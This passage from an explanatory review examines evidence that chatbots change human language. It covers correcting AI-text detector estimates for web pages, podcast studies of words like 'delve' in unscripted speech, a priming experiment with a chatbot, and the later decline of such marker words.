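Commercial sites clearly differ from the rest, but the fluctuations in the last two rows are not worth interpreting. The .gov figure of 0.76%, for example, represents five of 669 pages.

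### Correcting for detector errors

A detector makes two kinds of mistake. It flags some human pages, at a false-positive rate $f$, and it catches only a proportion $s$ of the machine-written ones, which is its sensitivity. If $\theta$ is the true share of machine-written pages, the share it flags is a weighted average, as in the marker-word formula:

$$q = \theta s + (1-\theta) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

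Pages collected in 2021 provide an estimate of $f$, since almost every flag on a page older than ChatGPT must be a mistake. On .com pages that rate was 1.09%. For early 2026, a perfectly sensitive detector would give

$$\theta = \frac{0.0935 - 0.0109}{1 - 0.0109} \approx 8.4\%,$$

and one with a sensitivity of 0.9 would give 0.0826/0.8891, or about 9.3%. In the second case the false alarms and the misses almost cancel out, and the raw figure is about right.

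False positives make up a much larger share of a detector's flags when machine text is rare. In early 2023 the detector flagged 1.63% of .com pages, and about two-thirds of those flags would have been false. More than half of the .edu flags in 2026 would also have been false.

A sensitivity of 0.9 may be too high, although Pangram reports that the open model missed only 6% of machine texts on the hardest of its own benchmarks. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors and found that they caught nearly all text that a model wrote from a basic prompt, but missed 10% to 18% of passages in which it imitated a particular author. Visokay and colleagues put Open Pangram's sensitivity at about 0.73 for English texts from collections outside its training data. With that sensitivity, the estimate for .com pages would be 11.6%.

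Benchmarks are an even worse guide to false positives. Visokay and colleagues chose a cut-off at which the detector would flag 1% of human benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022. Old web pages are therefore much better for estimating $f$ than a developer's test set.

Pew Research Center checked its results by running 62,370 of the pages through Pangram's commercial model. The two models agreed on 96% of pages, but because most pages are human-written, two detectors that each flagged a similar number at random would agree on about 90%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.61. If the models flagged similar numbers of pages, only about six in ten of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. The overall percentages were close, but the team had chosen the cut-off of 0.2 to make them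 so. The check is most useful for the early snapshots, where the commercial model flagged almost nothing, which supports treating the 1% as false positives.

The correction also assumes that $f$ has not changed since 2021, so, like the marker-word estimates, it would count people who have picked up a chatbot's style as chatbot users. If such people raised $f$ to 3%, the estimate for .com pages would fall from 8.4% to 6.5%. The flags alone can't show whether $f$ has changed. When Visokay and colleagues let the false-positive rate drift from month to month in a trial run, their final estimate ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They settled on a model in which the detector's accuracy changes only once, after 2021.

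### Why the chatbot habits did not rise together

Bestvater and colleagues also counted four habits associated with chatbots. One is negative parallelism, the "it's not just X, it's Y" construction. The first four columns of figures show uses per 10,000 words on dated pages published since ChatGPT's release, and the last shows the share of all .com pages flagged.

| Half-year | AI vocabulary | Negative parallelism | Oxford commas | Em dashes | Flagged .com pages |
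|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 11.9 | 0.87 | 34.0 | 5.8 | 1.6% |
| Late 2023 | 21.4 | 1.88 | 42.6 | 4.2 | 2.8% |
| Early 2024 | 25.7 | 1.90 | 46.3 | 5.3 | 3.8% |
| Late 2024 | 23.6 | 2.08 | 44.1 | 4.6 | 4.7% |
| Early 2025 | 24.8 | 2.52 | 48.4 | 6.3 | 5.5% |
| Late 2025 | 28.2 | 2.72 | 51.1 | 8.6 | 6.6% |
| Early 2026 | 26.0 | 2.36 | 55.5 | 11.2 | 9.4% |

The essay reports that AI vocabulary has more than doubled since 2023 and that negative parallelism has nearly tripled. Both claims depend on the table's first row, which covers the first half of 2023. Two-thirds of each increase came between that row and the next, and since the second half of 2023 the vocabulary has grown by only 21% and negative parallelism by 26%. The first row is also the least reliable, because it includes only pages that had a date and were no more than about seven months old. No page in the table is older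 than ChatGPT, so there is no baseline from before its release.

From early 2024 to early 2026, use of the AI vocabulary barely changed, while the share of .com pages that were flagged grew two and a half times. Em dashes were no more common in late 2024 than in early 2023, but then more than doubled. If chatbots had kept the same style and only produced more text, all four habits should have risen with the amount of text.

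The models may have changed. If the amount of machine text doubles and a word's overall frequency stays the same, the word's average excess frequency in machine text must have halved. Newer models may well use fewer of the listed words and more em dashes. Lists of marker words do become outdated in this way, as happened with "delve". But the Pew team did not identify which models wrote the pages, so its data cannot confirm this explanation.

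The samples also differ: the flagged share covers all .com pages, old and new, while the figures for writing habits cover only new pages with dates. As new pages accumulate, the flagged share of the whole web will rise even if the machine-written share of new pages stays constant. Graphite found that this share has stayed near half of new articles since early 2025, which would explain why the vocabulary of new pages stayed flat. But this can't be the full explanation, because Bestvater and colleagues found an even more pronounced rise in flags among new pages, and it doesn't explain the em dashes.

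The word list is a further weakness. Its 27 entries include "delve" and "tapestry", but also "key", "significant", "essential" and "perfectly", which are far more common and suit any product description. A snapshot with more shopping pages would raise the total even if chatbots had written none of them. Because the common words also count towards the total, it cannot show that "delve" itself has doubled, although the essay names it as an example.

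### From pages to readers

Web data can indicate how much machine-written text is available for people to read, but they can't show that anyone's language or norms have changed. A page flagged as machine-written is not evidence of how its author writes without a chatbot, let alone of how its readers write.

Counting pages is a crude way to measure even exposure, because a page that nobody visits counts as much as a popular one. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score that is high for sites with many links from other well-linked sites. Machine-written or machine-edited text appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia's and the European Union's, and on 27.5% of pages from the least central, such as those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The most central group has about 4% of the pages, but someone who followed links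 at random would spend about 30% of their time there. Graphite likewise reports that most articles written mainly by machine don't appear in Google's search results. The typical web page is therefore more likely to be machine-written than the typical page someone reads.

Common Crawl misses a lot of what people read. It can't reach pages behind logins, and it leaves out many of the big social media platforms, emails, and people's conversations with chatbots. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may read far more machine-written text in those conversations than on websites.

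### The loss of a clean record

Linguists have long used the web as a convenient record of how people write, but machine text has made it unreliable for this purpose. This is one reason wordfreq, a software library that gives the frequency of words in more than 40 languages, is no longer updated, according to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*. Its data end in 2021. When announcing the end of updates, its creator, Robyn Speer, wrote, "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." Speer's *Why wordfreq will not be updated* gives other reasons too, saying that X and Reddit have closed off their data and that Speer dislikes what the field has become.

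Even if only about a tenth of English pages are machine-written, they can greatly inflate the frequency of a word that people rarely use. Suppose chatbots use a word 100 times as often as people do and wrote 9% of the text in an archive. The word will appear about ten times as often in the archive as in human writing alone (0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 100 = 9.9).

Filtering the archive with a detector is only a partial solution. At a sensitivity of 0.9, about 1% of the remaining text would still be machine-written, which is enough to double the word's apparent frequency. A researcher who found this increase could not tell whether people had taken up the word or the filter had missed machine-written text. The filter would also introduce the opposite error. It would tend to delete the pages that show internalisation, because people who have picked up a chatbot's style are the ones a detector is most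 likely to mistake for a machine.

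## Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Unscripted speech avoids much of this problem because people can't paste a chatbot's words into an answer they are making up as they talk. They speak too quickly to weigh each word, so they mostly use words that already come to mind easily. A rise in "delve" in such speech is therefore much better evidence that people have internalised the word than the same rise in journals or on websites. Podcast archives also provide a baseline, with many thousands of hours of conversation from before ChatGPT.

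### Seventeen podcasts

Anderson and colleagues chose popular US podcasts about science and technology because their speakers were likely to encounter chatbot prose early. They listened to a sample episode of each podcast to check that the speech was unscripted. They took equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, excluding that year, for a total of 22.1 million words from 1,326 episodes of 17 podcasts.

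They then looked for 34 marker words that had become considerably more common in writing after ChatGPT's release. Twenty appeared in the transcripts, where fourteen had become more common and six less common. The weighted average change was a rise of 23%, or 0.210 in natural logarithms. This was 3.7 standard errors above zero (a z-score of 3.7), and the usual threshold for significance is 1.96. As a baseline, the team used 87 synonyms of the marker words, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". These rose by an average of 3%, which was not significant.

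The 23% is somewhat too high. The rates in the paper's table reproduce both the 0.210 and the z-score if the comparison uses raw counts, but the later transcripts contain about 6% more words. Dividing the counts by the number of words lowers the average rise to about 16% and the z-score to about 2.6. The same correction turns the synonyms' small rise into a fall of about 3%, so the two groups still differ.

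The results for single words are less consistent. "Surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant" all rose by a statistically significant amount, although "align" may have risen because people were talking about aligning AI with human values. "Crucial" and "realm", both typical chatbot words, fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words, but the increase was not statistically significant.

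The team matched the two periods by number of episodes, which doesn't guarantee the same mix of speakers. Lex Fridman's podcast, known for very long interviews, supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. If its guests say "surpass" more than other people do, the average use of the word will rise even if nobody has changed how they talk.

Synonyms are also an awkward baseline, because if people start saying "delve" instead of "examine", the fall in "examine" will exaggerate the change. Use of "examine" fell by 32% and use of "investigate" by 25%. But "investigate" lost about seven uses per million, five times as many as "delve" gained, so most of its fall must have another cause. Anderson and colleagues draw no conclusion about what caused the overall rise, because they have no counterfactual.

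### Finding spontaneous episodes

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) set out to build one in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. Hiromu Yakura, who speaks English as a second language, told Worldcrunch that the project grew out of noticing "delve into" creeping into both writing and speech. The team revised the paper heavily in July 2026, adding new podcast data and an experiment. The podcast results below come from that version.

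The team started with 1,407,131 English-language episodes from a public catalogue, published between January 2017 and April 2026. Software checked ten minutes from the middle of each and kept the 931,450 with at least two speakers and four exchanges. Since two people can also read from a script, the team then filtered for spontaneous speech. Three people who didn't know the study's purpose rated how spontaneous 399 episodes sounded, listening for "ums", repetitions and self-corrections, and the team trained a classifier to predict their ratings from the audio. At the chosen cut-off, the classifier was about 90% accurate and kept 824,634 episodes.

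The team then transcribed everything with one speech-recognition model. They had found that "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. Anderson and colleagues used the podcasts' own transcripts where they could, so a similar change at one of their 17 shows could have affected their counts.

Most uses of "swift" in podcasts refer to something other than speed, such as Taylor Swift, a programming language or a banking network. The team therefore used a language model to check each use of the candidate words in context and discard those with the wrong meaning.

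### The GPT score

To decide which words to follow, Yakura and colleagues had three versions of GPT edit scientific abstracts from before or around ChatGPT's release, with requests such as "Please polish this text". They compared each word's document frequency in the edited abstracts, $p_{\text{GPT}}$, with its document frequency in the originals, $p_{\text{human}}$. The word's GPT score is the difference in log-odds:

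$$\text{GPT score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{GPT}}}{1-p_{\text{GPT}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}}.$$

A word that occurs in one in 1,000 originals and 50 in 1,000 edited versions scores about 4. "Delve" has the highest score, slightly above that. A word that GPT neither adds nor removes scores zero. Nobody knows which models and prompts people used, or on what kinds of text, so the team calculated the score under 1,000 random mixtures of these and took the median.

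The GPT score has a big advantage over most lists of marker words, including the one Anderson and colleagues used, because it depends only on what the model does to a text. Researchers usually put a word on such a list partly because it has become more common since 2022, which makes a further rise elsewhere less surprising. A high GPT score does not guarantee that a word will become more common in speech, and several high-scoring words did not.

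### A control made of other words

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of unaffected series that matches the affected series before an event. Economists use the method when a policy applies to only one place. To study California's tobacco-control programme, for example, they combined other states into an artificial California that had no such programme. Yakura and colleagues combined other words in the same way to estimate how often people would have said "delve" without chatbots.

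The team chose those other words, called donors, in three steps. They first removed the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because people who start using "delve" might use its synonyms less. They then kept only words with GPT scores near zero. From the remaining words, they took the 100 whose usage trends were most similar to that of "delve" in the six years before ChatGPT. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, written about an earlier version, describes the controls as mixtures of synonyms such as "examine" and "explore", the kind of words the current method excludes.

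Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the share of episodes containing "delve" in month $t$, and $x_{jt}$ the same quantity for donor $j$. A computer then finds the weights $w_j$ that minimise

$$\sum_{t\,\le\,\text{Nov 2022}} \Big(y_t - \sum_j w_j x_{jt}\Big)^2, \qquad w_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j w_j = 1.$$

Suppose "delve" had grown slowly before ChatGPT, one donor had grown twice as fast, and another had stayed flat. An equal mix of the two donors would match it. After November 2022 the weights stay fixed, and the mix becomes the counterfactual. (The team smoothed the earlier series before fitting, so that the weights would follow the trend and not the monthly noise.)

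The fitted control for "delve" in science and technology podcasts consists mainly of "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). When economists apply this method to neighbouring states, the shared national economy is a reason to expect that the states would have kept moving together. Nothing comparable connects "delve" with "dose" and "Mars". Their curves were similar for six years, but if that was a coincidence, they would probably have diverged eventually.

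### How often chance does as well

To find out how often such a match worsens on its own, the team ran a placebo test. They gave each of the 100 donors its own synthetic control and measured how much worse the fit became after ChatGPT's release. For "delve", the mean squared error after the release was 4.18 times what it had been before. The typical monthly gap between "delve" and its control grew from about 13% to about 29%. None of the 100 donors had a larger error ratio, which gives $p = 1/101$, or 0.010, the lowest value the test can produce with 100 donors.

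The result depends somewhat on how the team chose the control. Without the filters for meaning and GPT score, four donors showed an effect at least as strong as that of "delve", and $p$ rose to 0.050. A simpler way of weighting the donors gave $p = 0.040$. "Delve" stands out in every version, but 0.010 is the lowest $p$ among them.

To test many words at once, the team measured how far each word's trend bent away from its control. They took the monthly gap between the word and its control, $\Delta y_t$, in base-10 logarithms, and fitted a line with a possible change of slope at ChatGPT's release, $T$:

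$$\Delta y_t = \alpha + \beta_{\text{pre}}\,t + \beta_{\text{post}}\,\max(t - T,\,0) + \varepsilon_t.$$

The coefficient $\beta_{\text{post}}$ is the change in slope. The line covers the 18 months to the end of May 2024, when OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 as the default model for free users.

Science and technology podcasts contained 3,535 words common enough to analyse. Of the 36 in the top 1% by GPT score, 28 had a positive change in slope, and for 13 of them the 95% interval excluded zero. The average change across the 36 words was +0.030. With the GPT scores shuffled among the words at random, the average for the top 1% rarely exceeded +0.013. Leaving out "delve" lowers the observed average to +0.027, so that word alone doesn't explain the result. Words that GPT tends to remove showed no matching fall.

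In another placebo test, the team moved the assumed release date to each of 28 earlier months and compared the 24 months before that date with the 18 months after. The real date gave a larger average change in slope than any of the false ones, so $p = 1/29$, or 0.034, again the lowest possible value. This is weaker evidence than 28 independent tests would give, because each window covers three and a half years and starts only a month after the previous one. The six years before ChatGPT are too short to fit two windows that don't overlap.

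### The size of the rise

The team averaged the gap for "delve" over months 13 to 18 after the release. The p-values are one-sided, so they test only for a rise.

| Podcasts | "Delve" compared with its control | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | +22% to +63% | 0.010 |
| Education | +32% | −5% to +75% | 0.059 |
| Business | +31% | 0% to +67% | 0.040 |
| All categories | +9% | −15% to +32% | 0.218 |
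| Sports | −7% | −40% to +41% | 0.663 |

The clear effect is in science and technology. In the sample from all categories, which comes closest to podcasts in general, the estimate is small and the data are compatible with no change at all. (By early 2026 "delve" had fallen back in every category.)

The interval for sports is so wide that it almost includes the 44% found in science, so sports is not a reliable unexposed comparison group. By a rough calculation from the two intervals, the categories differ by about 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance. A decline from science to sports would fit with words spreading outwards from heavy chatbot users, but these data are only weak evidence of that decline.

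The average for the top 1% of words needs converting before it means much. A change in slope of +0.030 base-10 units a year, continued for a year and a half, comes to

$$10^{\,0.030 \times 1.5} = 10^{\,0.045} \approx 1.11,$$

so by mid-2024 these words were appearing in about 11% more episodes than their controls predicted. The paper also reports a median peak of about 50%, which sounds much more dramatic. A peak is the highest point a word's curve reached, whenever that was. The 11% is where a straight line from the release date ends after 18 months, averaged over all 36 words, including the eight that didn't rise. Peaks exaggerate the typical level, since they pick out each word's best moment, while the straight line plays down a rise that began late. Anyone who wants to know how much this vocabulary had grown in speech by a given date should start from the 11%.

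### Why one study could see "delve" and the other could not

Two teams estimated almost the same rise in "delve", though only one found it statistically significant. Anderson and colleagues found a 47% rise in uses per million words. Yakura and colleagues found a 44% rise in document frequency, relative to a control. They also calculated uses per word spoken in science and technology podcasts, which is closer to Anderson and colleagues' measure, and found that this rate rose by a factor of 1.5.

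The difference lies in the amount of data. At 2.93 and 4.30 uses per million, 11 million words per period contain only about 32 and 47 uses of "delve". If the uses occur independently, like random events at a steady rate, then for rates $r_1$ and $r_2$ and $N$ million words per period,

$$z = \frac{r_2 - r_1}{\sqrt{(r_1 + r_2)/N}} = \frac{1.37}{\sqrt{7.23/11}} \approx 1.7.$$

This falls short of 1.96. Even if the true rise was exactly 47%, a study of this size would detect it only about 40% of the time. For the customary 80%, the expected $z$ must be about 2.8, which requires

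$$N = \frac{2.8^2 \times 7.23}{1.37^2} \approx 30$$

million words per period, nearly three times what the team had. The real requirement is higher, because uses are not independent: several may come from the same guest. Yakura and colleagues had 737,083 hours of audio. At the speaking rate in their earlier collection, that is more than seven billion words, over 300 times as many as Anderson and colleagues had. The new collection came from tens of thousands of shows, and removing the ten science and technology shows that used "delve" most made almost no difference.

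The two studies' results agree less closely for other words. The table lists nine words that both teams tracked, with an asterisk where the change in the smaller study was significant.

| Word | Uses per million before 2022 | Uses per million after 2022 | Change | Among the twelve clearest rises in Yakura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141%* | Yes |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140%* | Yes |
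| meticulous | 0.46 | 1.03 | +126% | Yes |
| delve | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% | Yes |
| intricate | 2.75 | 4.04 | +47% | No |
| showcase | 1.37 | 1.46 | +6% | Yes |
| comprehend | 3.66 | 3.79 | +3% | No |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25%* | Yes |
| groundbreaking | 3.20 | 1.89 | −41% | Yes |

The result for "groundbreaking" could be due to small numbers, since the word occurred only a few dozen times in each period. Small numbers are less likely to explain the fall in "crucial", which was significant and started from about 200 occurrences before 2022. A plausible reason for that fall is the changing mix of speakers in the 17 podcasts. A single word in a corpus of this size is weak evidence for or against chatbot influence.

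### Can a chatbot put a word in someone's mouth?

Podcast data can't show what any one speaker had been reading. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran a preregistered experiment with 496 people recruited online in April 2026.

Each participant played a picture game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The participant saw six cartoon images and asked the chatbot questions to find out which one it had been given. After guessing, the participant described the correct image aloud. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to use only one word from each of nine pairs of synonyms. With one participant it always said "mug", "repair" and "fractured", and with another it said "cup", "fix" and "cracked". The researchers assigned the words at random, so participants' existing preferences could not systematically favour the chatbot's word.

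After twelve rounds, participants spent three minutes on number and shape puzzles. They then described three new images aloud, without the chatbot, for an imagined future player. They used the chatbot's word in 58% of cases and its synonym in 23%, a difference of 36 percentage points before rounding. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language, only 15 people (3%) had spotted the pattern. Later, when shown both words, participants chose the chatbot's word 63% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

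The experiment shows that a short conversation with a chatbot can change which words a person says aloud a few minutes later, usually without the person noticing. A study of podcasts could not show this, however large it was. The effect is about as big as those in comparable studies of two people talking, but the experiment had no human partner for comparison, so it doesn't show whether people pick up words more readily from a chatbot than from each other.

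Saying "delve" on a podcast is very different from what participants did in this game. They already used both words in each pair in everyday life, so the chatbot only had to influence their choice between "cup" and "mug", whereas someone who starts saying "delve" has to bring a rare, bookish word into casual speech. The game also gave participants unusually intense practice, with each word relevant in four of the twelve rounds. Participants described those images aloud themselves, so they may have been repeating their own recent speech as much as the chatbot's. Because the final task was part of the same game, they may also have treated the chatbot's words as the ones that worked in it.

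Three minutes is also far too short to show a lasting habit. The paper interprets the result as "entrenchment rather than transient alignment", but acknowledges in its limitations that one session captures only an early signal. A person might say "mug" for the rest of the afternoon and go back to "cup" the next day.

### Other explanations for the rise in podcasts

The spontaneity filter can miss scripted language, which matters for "delve" in particular. It classifies each episode from its middle, deliberately avoiding the introduction and the ending, but the transcripts average nearly an hour and appear to cover whole episodes. An otherwise spontaneous conversation may therefore open with a host reading a chatbot's text, such as "Today we delve into the science of sleep." The host is using the chatbot as a tool, but under document frequency one such sentence counts as much as a guest's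 unprompted use of the word.

A small number of these introductions could produce the result. At the earlier rate of 2.93 uses per million words, and with roughly 9,000 words per episode, fewer than 3% of episodes would have contained "delve" before ChatGPT, so a 44% increase amounts to about one extra episode in a hundred. "Groundbreaking", "innovative" and "showcase", which also rose clearly, would suit a guest's introduction too, though "hinges" and "alongside" seem less typical. Repeating the analysis without the first few minutes of each episode would help show whether introductions explain the increase. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with advertisements and prepared questions in their transcripts, and expect its effect to be small.

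Science and technology podcasts also discussed AI a great deal in 2023, and words such as "GPU", "Python" and "vector" became more common in them even though ChatGPT doesn't favour those words. Some of the words it does favour fit the same conversations, in which a new model "surpasses" an old one or "boasts" more parameters. A control made of "arc", "dose" and "Mars" can't correct for this change in topic. Shuffling GPT scores among all the words doesn't correct for it either, because 36 random words don't share a subject or a level of formality as ChatGPT's favourites do. The change in topic is a weaker explanation for "delve" and "meticulous", which suit any topic.

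Yakura and colleagues give most attention to the possibility that ChatGPT also affected the donor words. They say they chose words it neither favours nor avoids, and that even if it did affect them, the gap would still reflect the difference between favoured and neutral words. This is a good defence of the claim that ChatGPT's preferences matter, but the estimated size of the effect could still be wrong. If ChatGPT had lowered the use of the donor words by 5%, a gap of 44% would mean that "delve" had risen by only 37% (1.44 × 0.95 = 1.37).

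The words may already have been spreading among people, and ChatGPT may have picked them up from that trend. Juzek and Ward found that most marker words in scientific English were becoming more common before 2022. The synthetic control accounts for a steady earlier trend because it has to match that trend. The team adds that the slope of the gap before the release was close to zero for most words. This is limited reassurance, because the weights were chosen to make the fit as good as possible, which tends to flatten the gap. A word about to enter the steep part of an S-curve would pass the same check. The team's stronger replies are that no earlier date produces a comparable change across the whole group, and that random assignment rules out reversed cause and effect in the experiment. However, the experiment shows only that chatbots can change a person's vocabulary, not that they caused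 this rise.

The date of the break is less precise than a vertical line at November 2022 suggests. When the date isn't fixed in advance, the strongest break comes in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. Internalisation would involve some delay, because people had to start using chatbots and read a lot of their prose before picking up the words. The team can also point out that the average change stays within the range of chance at every date before the release and rises only when the window includes it. But a cause with an unspecified delay is harder to test. By the autumn of 2023, podcasters had also had time to start writing their introductions with chatbots, and AI had become a much more popular subject.

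Podcast speakers are also an unusual group because they choose to talk in public and, in these studies, do so in English. Anderson and colleagues selected people likely to meet chatbot prose early, and they remark that a study of rural sermons would probably find nothing. They defend the choice by arguing that new expressions often begin in a subgroup, as "touch base" did in business. Their selection makes the study more sensitive to an early change, but it provides little evidence of how far the change has spread.

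Some speakers in the most recent recordings may be AI-generated. On one day, the Podcast Index flagged 45.7% of new shows as possibly made by AI, according to Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*. Yakura and colleagues drew their episodes from the same index. TechRadar notes that Google's NotebookLM can turn a few documents into a chat between two artificial hosts, which would pass a filter that looks for two speakers taking turns. The main analysis ends in May 2024, before most AI-generated shows appeared, but anyone extending it to 2026 would need to remove these shows first.

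## The rise and fall of "delve"

"Delve" became more common in research abstracts throughout 2023, became notorious in the spring of 2024, and then declined, first in writing and soon afterwards in speech. Chatbot use kept growing, so the decline can't simply mean that people stopped using chatbots.

### Three weeks of publicity

The public discussion began quite suddenly. Juzek and Ward cite a social media post by Nguyen on 30 March 2024, then a web page by Shapira titled "Delving into 'delve'", then a social media post by Koppenburg on 1 April. On 11 April, the legal scholar Guadamuz (2024) described a growing controversy over whether the word was an easy way to spot machine text. Guadamuz had used it regularly before AI and was sad to see it go. A week later, the programmer Willison (2024) noted that Nigerians had taken offence when the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a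 sign of bad writing.

The effect on scientists' writing seems to have been almost immediate. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words month by month in 1.29 million abstracts from arXiv, a site where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal. "Delve" and "showcasing" peaked between January and March 2024. From April, both became less common, as did several other well-known chatbot words, such as "intricate" and "realm". "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

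Geng and Trotta had named "significant" as a ChatGPT word in April 2024, but their paper had only 11 citations, compared with 87 and 58 for two papers that drew attention to words such as "intricate" and "showcasing". Geng and Trotta suggest that fewer authors heard about "significant", and that such a common word wouldn't arouse suspicion anyway. Their data can't separate these two reasons, because the most publicized words were also rarer and showier.

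### How far it has fallen

Anderson and colleagues counted about 22 uses of "delve" per million words in PubMed abstracts in 2024 and about 15 in the first quarter of 2025. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million full texts from MDPI, a large open-access publisher. The table shows the share of articles that contain each exact word.

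| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| showcasing | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| pivotal | 4.5% | 8.3% | 17.9% | 18.0% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| robust | 16.0% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.8% |

Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025. "Delve" lost more than half its share, but was still about four times as common as in 2022.

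Most chatbot words do not seem to have declined as "delve" did. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14,484 words in 2.5 million full texts from five disciplines. It found 796 words that surged after 2022 and only 71 that rose and then dropped, with "delve" at the top of the second list. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) found that the use of marker words from published lists also peaked around 2024 and then faded in the papers of a large computing conference.

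In podcasts, Yakura and colleagues found that the gap between "delve" and its synthetic control peaked around mid-2024 and then reversed. Over the last six months of their data, which end in April 2026, use of the word was 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts, 11% below in education, 30% below in business and 35% below in the sample from all categories. The 95% interval for the last figure is 7% to 57% below.

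The fall in "delve" more than reversed its rise. In science and technology, the word went from 44% above its control to 15% below, a fall of about 41% relative to the control (0.85/1.44 = 0.59). In the general sample, where it had never clearly risen, it went from 9% above to 35% below, a fall of about 40%. Its use therefore fell about as much among speakers who had hardly taken it up as among those who had. The main reservation is that a control made of unrelated words may not stay reliable for more than three years.

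### Deletion, avoidance or new models

Writers may be deleting "delve" from machine text. If so, published papers should keep a model's less famous favourites but lack the notorious ones, and the notorious words should decline after they are publicised. The arXiv abstracts fit this well. Geng and Trotta point out that the fall had already begun in April 2024. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o, to which another team had attributed the fall, until May. Removing such words also takes little effort. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four notorious words while revising abstracts, it used them less but didn't drop them completely.

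However, people don't always remove the signs of a chatbot. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues asked 81 people to edit chatbot drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The edited texts were still closer in style to the chatbot's writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. The em dash is one of the best-known signs of machine text, but it was still spreading in medical preprints in late 2025, when it appeared in 23.5% of their Discussion sections (*Em-ergence of the em-dash*, 2026).

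Newer models may also use "delve" less often. If so, the word should become rarer even in unedited machine text, and the use of other words should change at the same time, including words nobody has warned against. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models from four companies rewrite 2,000 abstracts that predate ChatGPT, and found that the newer models no longer used "delve" and "intricate". Yakura and colleagues found a much weaker preference for "delve" in GPT-5 than in early GPT models.

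The best evidence for this explanation comes from the word "together". Older models tend to use it rarely and newer ones use it often, and in real arXiv abstracts it became much less common and then rapidly more common. "Together" had no reputation as a chatbot word, so it isn't plausible that writers caused this pattern by deleting or avoiding it. New models therefore change the vocabulary of published abstracts, and they would probably have reduced the use of "delve" even without the publicity.

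Neither explanation easily accounts for the decline in speech. If chatbots had merely stopped supplying "delve", its use in conversation should have drifted back towards the control, but it fell below it. People might be copying newer models, which use the word less, but Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in speech among words that GPT underuses. A simpler explanation is that speakers avoid "delve" because it now makes them sound like a chatbot, or like someone who relies on one. Anderson and colleagues suggest a similar stigma in scientific writing, but call this speculation.

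"Meticulous" and "showcase" also fit this account. Both remain unusually common in podcasts, although they became less common in MDPI's articles in 2025. Newer models may have stopped putting them into papers, while speakers who had picked them up kept using them because neither word is nearly as notorious as "delve". Two words are weak evidence, though, and the timing of the mid-2024 peak in speech doesn't show which explanation is right, because it came soon after both the publicity and the release of GPT-4o.

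Recordings of the same speakers over time would be a better test. Someone who regularly said "delve" in 2019 and no longer does can't have stopped because a chatbot no longer supplies the word. For writing, researchers would need drafts as well as published versions, to see whether the word was in the draft and then deleted. On present evidence, writers deleting the word best explains the sudden turn in April 2024, new models probably explain much of the later decline in writing, and speakers avoiding the word best explains why its use in speech fell below the control.

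### Why a word list ages

Excess use of a marker word like "delve" can fall because fewer people use chatbots or because the text chatbot users publish contains the word less often, so a fall doesn't show that chatbots are losing influence.

The MDPI figures show that tracking a single word can be misleading. Relative to 2022 shares, the excess for "delve" fell from 4.4 percentage points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2025, a drop of 64%, while the excess for "underscores" rose from 14.9 points to 22.1, an increase of 48%. Depending on which word a researcher tracked, chatbot use would seem to have fallen sharply or grown by half. If it did grow by half, the excess of "delve" within assisted papers must have fallen to about a quarter of its 2024 level (0.36/1.48). But the growth in "underscores" may be misleading too, since newer models might use that word more.

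The same problem affects whole lists of marker words. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that marker words declined in engineering abstracts in late 2025, while emphatic words kept rising and qualifying words kept falling. Ageing word lists may also help explain why AI vocabulary stayed flat in Pew's sample of web pages.

### What to count instead

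Geng and Trotta recommend tracking common words, because authors are unlikely to notice them. "Is" and "are" have become steadily less common in arXiv abstracts. Geng, Dong and Poibeau found the same for "the" and "of", which most of the models they tested use less than people do. Gray followed similar reasoning when compiling a list of fifteen words, leaving out any whose use had changed after March 2024.

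Effects on common words are harder to measure because their frequencies change by small proportions. Gray found that "potential", "significant" and "these" rose by less than 15% in 2024, so a small error in the counterfactual could account for much of the apparent effect. The same error would hardly matter for "delve", whose frequency multiplied several times over. The use of common words can also change with new models, as happened with "together".

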